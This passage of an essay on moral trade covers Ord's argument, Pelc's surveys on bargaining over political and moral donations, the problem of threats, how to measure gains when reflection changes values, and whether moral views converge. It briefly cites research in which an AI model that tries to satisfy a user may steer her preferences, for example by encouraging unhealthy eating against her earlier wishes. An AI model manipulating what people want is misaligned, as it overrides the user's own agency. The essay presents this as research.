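Another worry is that, on some moral theories, a gift to the poor has little or no moral worth if the giver doesn't care about the poor. Ord answers that Paul's act of persuading Victoria to give could still have moral worth, and that a theory would be puzzling if it implied that a world in which poor people got help was no better. He also points out that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder.

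A simple calculation supports Ord's claim that there is plenty of room for trade. Suppose Victoria and Paul can each think of ten possible concessions, and reflection independently rules out each one with a probability of one half. The chance that both still have something to offer is 99.8 percent. If the probability of ruling out each concession rises to nine in ten, the chance is still 42 percent. Each person needs only one permitted concession, so prohibitions have to cover nearly everything before they prevent trade altogether.

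The trades that survive may not be worth much, though. The calculation assumes that prohibitions are randomly distributed across issues, but people may be most likely to form them on the issues they fight over, where the other side would also give up the most for a concession.

Prohibitions that both sides share do much less harm to moral trade, because neither side is asking for the prohibited act. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, found that the left, centre and right could regard moral concerns such as care and fairness as equally inviolable. They differed over compromising on concerns that bind a group together, such as loyalty and authority. Reflection that strengthened only the shared prohibitions would prevent few trades between these groups.

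### Where the reply fails

Ord's reply works better for rules against doing something than for duties to do something. If Rebecca came to believe she had a duty to defend gun rights, withdrawing her gift to the gun rights charity would violate that duty, even though the balance over the bill would stay the same. She might still be free to cut some other spending in return for a concession from Christopher, but a person with enough duties of this kind would have no money or time left to trade with.

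The reply also fails when the objection is to the deal itself. Earlier, Victoria refused to pay Paul because it seemed to her like paying a man to stop beating his children. Pelc describes a similar objection from followers of Kant, who care about the reasons people act on. A supporter of abortion rights wants other people to support those rights because they see that autonomy and equality require it, and a deal gets her their cooperation without their agreement. But Pelc also gives a Kantian argument for moral trade, that a freely chosen exchange respects the other person's reason and agency. Reflection on Kant's ethics could therefore make someone more or less willing to trade.

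A person may also refuse because the offer insults her. Athanasiou, London and Zollman (2015), in *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers*, draw on a Kantian view that human dignity limits how people may use their power over others. They model the problem by modifying the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose a rich vegetarian offers a hungry family free groceries if they give up meat. The family would eat better and the vegetarian would spare some animals, but the family might still think they ought to refuse. No act in the deal is wrong by the family's standards, so Ord's reply doesn't help.

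Hardening can also make someone much more willing to trade. On the invented scores, Victoria would have given at most 5 percent of her income for Paul's vegetarianism. If she became convinced that reducing animal suffering comes before everything else, she would give up all she could spare. An absolute goal and an absolute rule can sound alike, but a rule forbids some concessions, while someone with an absolute goal is ready to concede almost anything else to advance it.

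### Will people with strong convictions trade?

In his surveys, Pelc presented people who had strong convictions with a version of Rebecca and Christopher's deal. In the first, he asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 to give to a political cause and that someone called Taylor was about to give $100 to the other side. They could agree that both would instead give to a children's hospital, an animal shelter or an environmental group, whichever the respondent had chosen. Half of the respondents considered gifts to the Democrats or Republicans, and 86 percent of that group accepted. The other half considered gifts to groups for or against abortion rights, and 73 percent accepted.

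He also asked them to name their main reservation.

| Main reservation | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor may not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses money more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

The two objections of principle together accounted for 18 percent of answers about parties and 29 percent about abortion. Distrust was the most common specific reservation on both issues, and a person can have that doubt without believing the deal is forbidden. When asked whether the deal would make the world better, people with strong views gave it an average of 6.5 out of 10, and people with weaker views gave it 7.2.

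Pelc then tried to make the deal less appealing by offering people a public park programme instead of a charity they had picked. This second survey covered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. About 83 percent still accepted, including 78 percent of people with strong partisan views and 88 percent of moderates. It made no real difference whether the person on the other side was a moderate or a committed opponent. In Pelc's model, a committed opponent should be a better partner, because stopping that person's gift is worth more. He suggests that people's dislike of committed opponents may have cancelled this out.

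One part of the first survey looks a little like reflection, because it gave some people something new to consider. Before seeing the deal, they read a short explanation of logrolling, in which members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to trade. The effect was strongest among people who tended to judge acts by rules and disappeared among those who tended to judge them by results.

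Pelc connects this with experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on taboo trade-offs, in which people have to weigh a sacred value against an ordinary one. By his account, threats to participants' sacred values led them to reaffirm those values more strongly. A few lines about Congress are far from careful thought, but their effect shows that a new consideration can make people less willing to trade.

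Pelc's evidence about rule-based thinkers is weaker than this suggests. In the first survey, people who leaned towards judging actions by their results were only slightly more likely to accept, and in the second he found no relationship. Religion mattered more. Atheists were more willing to trade in the second survey, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them.

All the deals were also hypothetical, and respondents couldn't change the terms. *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) used real payoffs. In three experiments, participants bargained over political policies, and those with stronger moral convictions about an issue tended to bargain more aggressively. This could explain why most people with strong views can accept a balanced deal they are offered, yet struggle to reach one themselves.

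Holding a strong view and seeing an issue as a moral one may affect willingness to compromise separately. Ryan's *No Compromise* (2017) found in three studies that people who saw an issue as a moral one were more likely to oppose compromise, punish politicians who compromised and give up material gains, on economic issues as well as others. According to *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, Pacific Standard's report on the research, the best predictors of unwillingness to compromise were how extreme a person's position was and whether they saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong. How important they thought the issue was did not predict it well. So reflection could make Paul care more about poverty without making him less willing to compromise, as long as he didn't come to see compromise over it as wrong.

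### When an offer of money makes things worse

A prohibition makes a person ignore a payment, and sometimes the payment increases their opposition. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Adding material incentives to a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

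On Ord's diagram, a side payment normally moves a deal towards the upper right for the person who receives it, but here it moved the deal the wrong way. The symbolic compromise worked better, and it is more like a moral trade than a purchase, since each side gives up something it holds sacred. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, similarly argue that settling such disputes may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns. In milder cases, Ord's suggestion of a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services might help. He thinks it might ease their anxiety about trading sacred values for ordinary ones.

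Even in this conflict, both sides preferred some deals to no deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible agreements, and both groups rated 55 of them above the status quo. The most popular combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone and the release of prisoners, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Both groups generally valued these more than deals that created an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. This fits Ord's view that people can trade around their prohibitions. But it doesn't show that leaders could have negotiated any of the 55, since researchers had put the packages together.

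Laboratory evidence is limited here. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, note that researchers usually can't make the outcomes of decisions about sacred values real. Participants can't actually give up a holy city, for example, so they may refuse imaginary offers that they would take if the benefits were real, or accept imaginary deals that they would find unbearable in practice.

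All these studies provide a good deal of evidence about how people bargain with their current convictions. The bigger gap is that they don't show whether the same people would become more or less willing to trade after thinking for months with a good adviser.

Reflection could make people more or less willing to trade over sacred values, partly because they hold things sacred for different reasons. Some sacred values signal loyalty to a group, and someone who discussed one privately with an AI adviser might find that she held it only out of loyalty to her neighbours. Another person might start with a vague feeling that some things aren't for sale and end with an argument for it. The 22 percent of Pelc's strong partisans who didn't accept the deal could include both kinds of people. A useful experiment would give the same people the same offers before and after they reflected, and compare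 them with others who waited as long without reflecting.

### Threats

Unlike an offer, which promises something the other side wants, a threat promises something the other side hates unless it gives way. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

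Threats are hard to spot on Ord's diagram because they move the default. Suppose Alice and Bob both score 0 without any threat, but Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives in to her demand. If she carries out the threat, Bob falls to −10 and Alice to −1, because mistreating animals leaves her slightly worse off too. If he gives in, Bob ends at −6 and Alice at 6. This looks like a good trade compared with the threatened outcome, since Bob gains 4 and Alice gains 7, but Bob is 6 worse off than if nobody had made threats.

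Whether Alice is trading or threatening depends on whether she would do the harmful thing if Bob didn't mind it. Paul eats meat because he finds it convenient, so Victoria's payment to him is an ordinary trade. Ord's cruder character, who starts eating meat hoping someone will pay him to stop, is closer to making a threat.

Clarifying what people value makes it easier to threaten them as well as to make them offers. If Victoria's adviser works out that chickens matter most to her and she tells Paul this to get a better deal, he also learns what would hurt her most. If reflection leads her to put that goal before everything else, she becomes an even better target, because she would give up almost anything to prevent the harm. People have little reason to threaten someone who is known never to give in, but if Paul doesn't believe Victoria would refuse, he may threaten her anyway and end up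 carrying out the threat.

Someone might carry out a threat that has already failed, even though doing so leaves her worse off, because she had committed to it in advance. Without that commitment, the person she threatened would have had little reason to take her seriously. Superintelligence could make ironclad contracts possible, and these might bind people to their threats as well as their promises.

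Even a few carried-out threats can do great damage on moral views that weigh bad things heavily. Suppose that resources spent on carrying out a threat do w times as much harm as they would otherwise have done good. If a fraction e of all resources goes to this, the value of the future as a share of what it could have been is

(1 − e) − we

which falls to zero when e = 1/(1 + w). If trade had doubled the value of the future, half that fraction is enough to wipe out the whole gain from trade.

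| Harm per unit of resources, compared with the good it could have done | Share of resources that cancels a doubling through trade | Share that cancels all the value |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 25% | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 5% | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 0.5% | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.05% | 0.1% |

A view can end up in the lower rows because it gives suffering more weight than happiness, or because it puts a limit on how good things can get but not on how bad. It can also end up there because suffering may take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

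Forethought compares how different kinds of moral view would fare if people could trade freely and a small but meaningful fraction of resources went to carrying out threats. It thinks a future close to the best possible is likely only on views that have an upper limit on value, add good and bad things together, and don't weigh bad things very heavily. If nobody carried out threats, it would be much more optimistic about every kind of view except linear ones. So linear values take trades away from people whose wants have no limit, while threats can ruin the future even for people who could have been satisfied with very little.

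This argument rests on arithmetic and examples, since nobody knows how often people would make or carry out threats after advanced AI. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the question closely and that there is little public writing about it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

People who refuse to make threats can still be threatened. Forethought notes that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They would need a legal system that prevented threats. Forethought doubts that all sides would agree to one or that it would last, but still thinks society should try hard to prevent threats, even if doing so requires sacrifices.

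## Measuring the gains when the values themselves change

Each party to a moral trade judges the gains by its own values. When reflection changes those values, it changes both the deal and the standard each party uses to judge it. This makes it hard to tell whether the gains have grown or shrunk, even if they can be measured exactly.

### Why the gains can't simply be subtracted

On the invented scores, the full deal was worth 4 points to Paul, because he gained 5 from Victoria's gift and lost 1 by giving up meat. If he comes to care a little about animals and loses only half a point by giving up meat, the deal is worth 4.5, and reflection seems to have added half a point.

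But the size of a point is arbitrary. If Paul doubled all his new scores, he would still accept and refuse the same deals, and his gain would be 9. If he halved them, his gain would be 2.25, and reflection would seem to have reduced it by 1.75. This doesn't matter while his values stay the same, because he can score every deal on one scale. But once his values change, whether reflection raised or lowered his gain depends on how we match the old scale to the new one.

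A sensible way to measure Paul's gain is in terms of something he values as much as he did before. He has only been thinking about animals, so a dollar for the poor is a good unit. If Victoria's extra gift comes to $500 a year, each point equals $100 for the poor, and his gain has risen from $400 to $450. This stops working if he rethinks poverty too. The result also depends on the unit. If the unit is how much he minds giving up meat, his gain has risen from 4 to 9, because he now minds half as much.

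What would happen without a trade can change as well. If Paul would now give up meat anyway, the original deal is worth 5 to him, since his side of it requires no extra sacrifice. But Victoria would lose 2, so she won't agree.

Clarification causes much less trouble. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes informed preferences from genuine value change. With informed preferences, a person had the same underlying preferences all along but didn't fully know them. When Paul found out that beef was the only meat he would miss, he learned about a taste he already had, so it was fair to compare his 4 points under the old deal with his 7.3 under the better one. Convergence and hardening usually involve genuine value change, in which case no single set of preferences covers both dates.

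Ord runs into the same problem when he tries to add up different people's gains. Ordinary trade improves people's wellbeing, which is similar enough between people for economists to estimate a total. Moral trade makes the world better according to each party's moral view, and he doubts that such gains can be sensibly added. If trade made the outcome 10 percent better according to every moral theory, that would be a kind of answer. But suppose the outcome's score rises from 100 to 110 on one theory and from 10 to 15 on another. The average of the two percentage gains is 30 percent, while adding the scores first gives a gain of about 14 percent and assumes that a point means the same on both theories. Many theories would not allow such scores at all. Paul before reflection and Paul after it are like two people with different moral views, so the same problems arise in adding up his gains.

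### Paul gives up meat for nothing

Suppose the deal has been running for a few years when Paul's AI adviser helps him see that animals matter. He would now stay vegetarian without the deal, so Victoria stops paying. Animals fare as before, but the poor lose several hundred dollars a year.

To score this, suppose Paul's new view adds 10 points for the animals he spares and leaves his other scores alone.

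| Outcome | Victoria's view | Paul's old view | Paul's new view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul eats meat, Victoria gives nothing extra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The deal | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Paul gives up meat unpaid, Victoria gives nothing extra | 10 | −1 | 9 |

The gains from trade have fallen from 8 and 4 to zero. Victoria is 2 points better off, because she keeps her money and still gets what she wanted from Paul. Paul loses 5 points when the trade lapses, on both his old and his new views, because that is what the gift was worth to him. He can be glad he changed his mind and still be sorry that the poor no longer receive the money.

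If they had never made a deal, Paul's conversion would look much better. Victoria's score would rise from 0 to 10, and the change would be a gain of 9 points on Paul's new view and a loss of 1 point on his old one. So the same reflection can do good or harm depending on whether there was a deal to lose. The choice between Paul's two views affects only the comparison without a deal, because they agree on the other one.

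### Three standards

One way to measure the gains is by the values Paul has now. Voorhoeve points out that people have a present interest in shaping what they will later want, and that scoring a change by their future preferences neglects this interest. Paul may reasonably not want to become someone who no longer cares about the poor, even if that person would be content. But Voorhoeve also finds it implausible to score a change only by present preferences, since this disregards the view the person would hold if the change took place. By Paul's old values, his new diet is an inconvenience that does no good, however strong the arguments about animals are.

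Present values may be less rigid than this, depending on what Paul wants now. Forethought distinguishes someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want to regardless of what she learned about ethics, from someone who wants to do whatever is best and currently believes that means helping the poor. Philosophers call the latter wanting the good *de dicto*. If Paul wants the good in this sense, his present values already favor deferring to good reflection, and his score for the new diet rises with his confidence that he reflected well.

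Another standard is the values he has after reflecting on more facts and arguments. But his later approval may be the product of whatever changed him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who first asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that tries to satisfy her as much as possible may do best by ignoring her first wishes and encouraging unhealthy eating habits. "Final Alice" is happy with this influence, but "initial Alice" might be horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a test based on satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want.

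Even without an adviser that pushes, it can be hard to tell whether a change in values deserves respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes groups of participants whose moral choices came to depend on fewer features of each case in later sessions. If they had stopped weighing all the information they had, an AI system should probably ignore the change. If they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later choices. The choices alone don't show which of these happened.

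Sometimes the later standard depends on which choice was made. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she stays single. Paul is in the opposite position, because he will be glad of whichever choice he makes. If he reflects, he will prefer having reflected by 9 points to 0, and if he doesn't, he will prefer having stayed as he was by 0 points to −1. Asking him afterwards therefore can't show which choice was better.

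The correct moral view, if there is one, would avoid these problems and make subtraction possible, because it stays the same while Paul changes. Nobody can simply look up what that view is, but this hardly matters for the lapsed deal. The animals do equally well in both outcomes, so a view that gives weight to the poor favours the deal whether or not animals count, unless Victoria finds a better use for her money. But to know whether Paul's conversion was an improvement when there was no deal, we need to know whether animals count.

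Someone unsure whether animals matter could weigh the two possibilities by how likely they are. On the scores above, Paul's conversion without a deal gains 9 if animals matter and loses 1 if they don't, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that they do. This calculation again requires one scale for both views. If there is no correct view, the gains can only be measured by the values that people have or would come to have.

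Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about decisions such as whether to become a parent, argues for combining the standards. Its author thinks a person choosing for her future selves should give their values some weight, perhaps somewhat less than her own, and may owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for her. Any weighting of the two Pauls' standards scores the lapsed deal as a loss of 5, and any that gives the new Paul's more than a tenth of the weight favours his conversion without a deal. It therefore makes sense to score a change by each standard first and decide how to combine them only if they disagree.

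### Counting trades and valuing the world

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* separates four quantities that are easy to confuse:

1. how far people realise the gains that trade without any friction could offer;
2. the moral gains from all the trades that actually take place;
3. the moral gains from trade for the correct view;
4. the value of the world, on the correct view, after trade.

Forethought thinks the last is what ultimately matters, but adds that someone unsure which moral view is correct should also care about the second, because it reflects how much most views gain.

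Suppose Paul's new view is correct. The table compares four versions of his story with Victoria, starting from a world where he eats meat and she gives nothing extra.

| What happens | Gains from trade (Victoria, Paul) | Gain from trade on the correct view | Value of the outcome on the correct view |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make the original deal | 8, 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Paul changes his mind and the deal lapses | 0, 0 | 0 | 9 |
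| Both change their minds, and Victoria gives 2 percent unprompted | 0, 0 | 0 | 19 |
| They learn more facts and make the better deal, with beef allowed | 8.8, 7.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

When both of them change their minds, trade disappears and the value of the world rises from 14 to 19. The change is also an improvement by Paul's old values, since an extra 2 percent for the poor raises his old score from 4 to 9. By Victoria's old values, however, she now gives too much, and her score falls from 8 to 6. When they learn more facts, trade and the value of the world both increase. This improvement is the easiest to measure because nobody's values have changed.

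The same thing can happen with hybrid goods. Suppose one group cares only about bliss, another cares only about wisdom, and each believes that nobody can have much of both. They live apart, and each gets 1 unit of value from its own half of the resources. Then their AI advisers design a society that is nine tenths as good as the ideal by each group's values. If the groups pool their resources to build it, each gets 1.8 units. Someone who cares about both bliss and wisdom would also favour the change.

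Measuring the gains from shared goods takes more care. In the example of the million galaxy owners, the gain from a deal rose from 999 to 99,999 as each person came to value the shared good a hundred times as much. But the deal fills all million galaxies with the same good in both cases, so the two outcomes are equally good by any fixed set of values. The extra gain comes entirely from the change in the owners' values.

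Judged by a fixed view that favours the shared good, reflection improves that world only if it leads to a deal that wouldn't otherwise have happened. It might well do this, because an assurance contract is more likely to succeed when people care more about the shared good. Trade and the value of the world then both grow, and the change in the galaxies is a better measure of the improvement than the owners' own scores.

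Large gains from trade can also leave the world with little value according to the correct moral view. If nobody with power holds that view, the groups in power could double their own value through trade without adding any value according to the correct view. Forethought worries about this when only a few people hold power, because a small group is less likely to include someone with the correct view.

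### People who won't follow their reflective selves

Scoring a deal by the values someone would hold after reflection assumes that she would accept those values as her own. Forethought's example of a birthday present casts doubt on this. Most people would buy the present now, without feeling that they had made a moral error, even if they expected to object to it after long reflection.

Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing or senseless, doubt that it would change their views, or see the person they would become as alien and unwelcome. Explaining the idea might not help, and Forethought compares the attempt to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Others might agree to reflect only within limits, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their worldview.

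Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives reasons to think that refusing isn't always a mistake. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to create intricate patterns of light that bounce off tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain why in terms he understands, but tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He could trust it, or he could conclude that its values have gone wrong. On the view he is examining, no independent fact about value could settle the matter.

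In a more ordinary example, a novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self is supposed to have considered everything, it has presumably read the novel. Afterwards she would say that the book opened her eyes, but Carlsmith thinks this approval is too easy to get, because almost any process that makes someone want a thing will also make her glad that it did.

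He still finds these imagined selves useful as advisers. They might disagree about a lot, but if no plausible version of him wants to spend his resources on eating bricks, he has a good reason not to. He has to decide for himself how far to trust them on everything else, and he thinks people have to make such choices now, since no ideal self can make them on their behalf.

If Paul takes this attitude, a deal that is good only by the values he would reach on reflection offers him nothing, so Victoria can't persuade him to sign by pointing out that he would approve after a million years of thought. An AI delegate would also need to know whether to bargain for his current values or his reflective ones, since pursuing the reflective ones could mean giving away things he loves now.

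One compromise is to make deals that expire. Forethought suggests that great powers could agree to share resources for about 20 years and then negotiate again, partly because neither side knows how its values will change. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, in part because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But whichever side is stronger when the deal expires can demand better terms, so both may race to become the stronger side. Victoria and Paul avoid most of this problem because either can end their deal at any time.

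### Outsiders and mistakes that both sides share

A moral trade only has to look good to the people who make it. The Nader and Gore supporters who swapped votes in 2000 preferred the result, but a supporter of George W. Bush had reason to think it made the world worse. A US federal appeals court later found that honest vote swaps without money were "at the heart of the liberty safeguarded by the First Amendment", but this legal protection didn't make the result any better for Bush's supporters.

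Ord calls such effects negative moral externalities. He accepts that they could outweigh the benefits of moral trade if they were common enough, but thinks this is very unlikely as long as people of all views take part. Many trades also please outsiders. An anti-poverty campaigner who has never met Victoria and Paul would welcome their deal, and people who share Ava's moral aims would benefit if her bet on moral realism paid off.

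His condition could fail after advanced AI. If only some groups had good AI delegates, the others would be outsiders to most deals. Reflection could also make outsiders care more about deals they aren't part of. Someone who is content with a good life in the Milky Way loses nothing when two strangers make a deal about a distant galaxy. If reflection gives her views about how all the galaxies should look, the same deal can make things worse for her. The strangers' own gains would be the same as before, so measuring only those gains would leave out her loss.

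Ord also considers whether trades could make things worse according to the correct moral view, which may be one that nobody holds. He thinks this is unlikely because people's moral views probably at least cluster near the correct one, so changes that are better on their views should usually be better on the correct view too. If people's views pointed systematically away from the truth, then moral education, strength of will and practical rationality would also make things worse, and moral trade would be a minor part of the problem.

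This argument covers trades in general, but a particular trade can still go wrong when both sides overlook the same thing. Suppose Victoria and Paul both assume that fish feel nothing, and Paul replaces beef with small fish. One cow provides as much food as a great many small fish, so if fish do matter, the deal may cause more suffering than his old diet did. Both would still count it as a success. If an AI adviser then convinced Victoria that fish suffer, she would ask Paul to give them up too. He would find the deal more of a burden and might want a larger gift, so both would probably see smaller gains from the trade. But the deal would no longer make things worse for animals.

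## Arguments over whether reflection would bring moral views together

Will MacAskill writes that he has been surprised by how many people he talks to, including some who deny that there are moral facts, expect careful thought to bring moral views together. They think that even if one person ruled the world, there would be a good chance of a near-best future, because the ruler would work out what was best and do it.

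Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that such convergence is unlikely. But its standard is demanding, since most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. The deal between Victoria and Paul would end if the two of them merely came to agree about animals and poverty. So even if people never agree exactly, their views might still become much closer, and the gains from trade depend on how close.

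### Facts and mistakes

Some moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. In Forethought's example, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes may rest on errors that a person would admit once someone pointed them out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he understood this, he would be horrified by his plan.

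AI advisers could help with both kinds of dispute. Forethought also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, and compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, thousands of years of human argument about ethics are weak evidence that better thinkers would keep arguing.

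His suggestion is hard to test, because people would have to agree on what counts as doing philosophy well. Researchers could more easily test the claim about facts by giving people the same evidence and seeing which disagreements remain, though Forethought offers no estimate of how many would.

Correcting people's factual beliefs always clarifies their views somewhat, but it brings two people's views together only if nothing else divides them. Rebecca and Christopher could agree about how well each gun campaign works and still disagree about guns. Better facts can also uncover a disagreement. Suppose two people both oppose euthanasia, one because she expects doctors to abuse it and the other because he thinks killing is always wrong. If good evidence showed that abuse was rare, she would change her mind but he wouldn't, and they would then have something to trade over.

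### Agreement and progress so far

Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* describes how several philosophers have argued from history. Michael Smith points out that moral argument helped to end past disagreements that once seemed as stubborn as today's, and he expects this to continue. Michael Huemer thinks moral views have moved in a liberal direction for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries, on slavery, war, torture and votes for women. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually overcome the biases that hid this. If so, better reflection should bring people's moral views still closer together.

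Forethought doubts that today's agreement will last. People with very different values agree about health, wealth and autonomy because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that getting what you want matters both want people to be healthy. With advanced technology, each could pursue their own ideal directly. The first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second might see little value in that.

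People with different moral views could begin by wanting the same improvements, such as curing easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty, but their priorities would eventually diverge. On this view, reflection and technology together would reveal differences that were always there. Moral trade might then matter more than it does now, because people who are still pursuing the same improvements have little to trade.

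Forethought also doubts the argument from progress. Modern people have modern values, so they naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Several explanations for the trend give no reason to expect it to continue. It may have been a single wave of change that could have gone another way, for instance if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they might not suit one where human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have come to resemble each other because this makes trade easier and war less likely.

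Progress also looks less steady from some points of view. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become smaller. Forethought estimates that if the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the US would now have more than a billion people. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion farmed land animals a year.

Much past progress came from groups who stood up for themselves through protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. Past progress is therefore an especially poor guide for Victoria's cause. AI advisers might make up for the missing advocates by putting the chickens' case to Paul, but only if he asks to hear it.

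### Agreement without good reasons

People sometimes come to agree for what Hassan calls arational reasons, which have nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. A skilled speaker can persuade people with a bad argument. In one experiment Hassan cites, Chinese men aged 18 to 26 were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People may also be afraid to disagree. In a 1936 study, Muzafer Sherif had people watch a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements became more alike when they had to describe them to the group.

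Power can have the same effect. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and later generations came to hold the new norms sincerely. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which faced intense pressure from the US government over polygamy. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

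Huemer replies to this kind of explanation that many countries turned against slavery, torture and the exclusion of women over a fairly short period, and that it would be a large coincidence if a separate local accident had caused each change. Hassan answers that one social process could explain the whole pattern without any moral facts. Nietzsche, for example, thought that the weak came to value equality because it protected them from the strong. Similar societies would then develop similar values, and those values would spread to new areas as people found better ways to protect themselves. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues against Huemer and thinks the history fits better with the view that there are no moral truths independent of human minds.

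Hassan argues that agreement alone can't show that people found the truth, and that settling the matter would take a real history of how moral views changed. He doesn't claim that Nietzsche was right, and he limits his argument to ordinary people, leaving out moral philosophers. A person with an excellent AI adviser might be more like a philosopher in this respect. But the adviser could also be a very skilled speaker, and the person might be poorly placed to object.

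How people came to agree doesn't affect the immediate gains from trade, but it does affect whether the agreement lasts. If Paul's neighbours shame him into giving up meat, Victoria has as little to offer him as if he had been convinced. Forethought notes that people with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate and trade with others. If advanced AI made people less dependent on their neighbours, some of this pressure would disappear, and people might voice disagreements they now keep to themselves.

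A society's moral views could also converge without anyone being persuaded. Forethought considers the idea that people who care about the distant future as much as the present will save more, and perhaps have more children, until they own most resources. But patient people can be selfish or devoted to a mistaken cause. The process might also be too slow if people make the most important decisions soon after advanced AI arrives.

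Forethought also mentions ideas so contagious that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them, and which then discourage further reflection. If such an idea spread to everyone, moral views would both converge and harden. Everyone would agree, leaving nothing to trade over, and nobody would want to reconsider. Whether such ideas exist is unknown.

### Wandering from a common start

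Another possible reason for today's agreement is that people have done very little moral reflection. Forethought compares this to two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot. Whichever way they go, they will still be close together. If they walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart. A difference of 1°, for example, would leave them about 1.7 miles apart.

Forethought suggests that reflection may be at least partly a random walk through the space of moral views. This assumes that nothing pulls people's views together, and a small invented model shows how much this assumption matters. Two people start at the same point and each takes one-unit steps in random directions. In the last two columns, each person also moves 1 percent or 10 percent of the way back towards a shared fixed point before every step.

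| Steps each has taken | Typical distance apart, no pull | With a 1 percent pull | With a 10 percent pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

Without a pull toward a common view, people keep drifting apart for as long as they reflect, but even a weak pull eventually stops this. After ten steps, someone who could see only the distance between them would struggle to tell a 1 percent pull from none. People have reflected so little that their present disagreements may be just as uninformative about whether a pull exists. A pull also brings together people who start far apart. With a 10 percent pull, an initial gap of 100 units would shrink to about half a unit after 50 steps, so nearly all the remaining distance would come from random drift.

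Moral views could converge because of moral truth, human psychology, or people talking to each other as they reflect. Yudkowsky thought the last of these mattered, and wanted his AI to work out what people would think if they "had grown up farther together" rather than in isolation. Someone who reflects only with her own AI adviser would miss some of that exchange with other people. Nobody has measured how strongly any of these factors would bring views together, and the kind of long reflection Forethought has in mind doesn't exist yet.

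If nothing pulled their moral views together, people would drift apart, but they wouldn't usually end up with opposed values. In the arrow model, two directions chosen at random from a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle apart, typically within about 6° of 90° when there are a hundred dimensions. Easygoing people can gain a lot from a deal at that angle, so random drift would give people more to trade over, unless their values became exacting.

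### If there are moral facts

Forethought thinks that widespread convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because people would then have something to converge on. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other. Or having a valuable experience might itself incline whoever has it to believe it is valuable, so very different beings who had it would reach the same conclusion.

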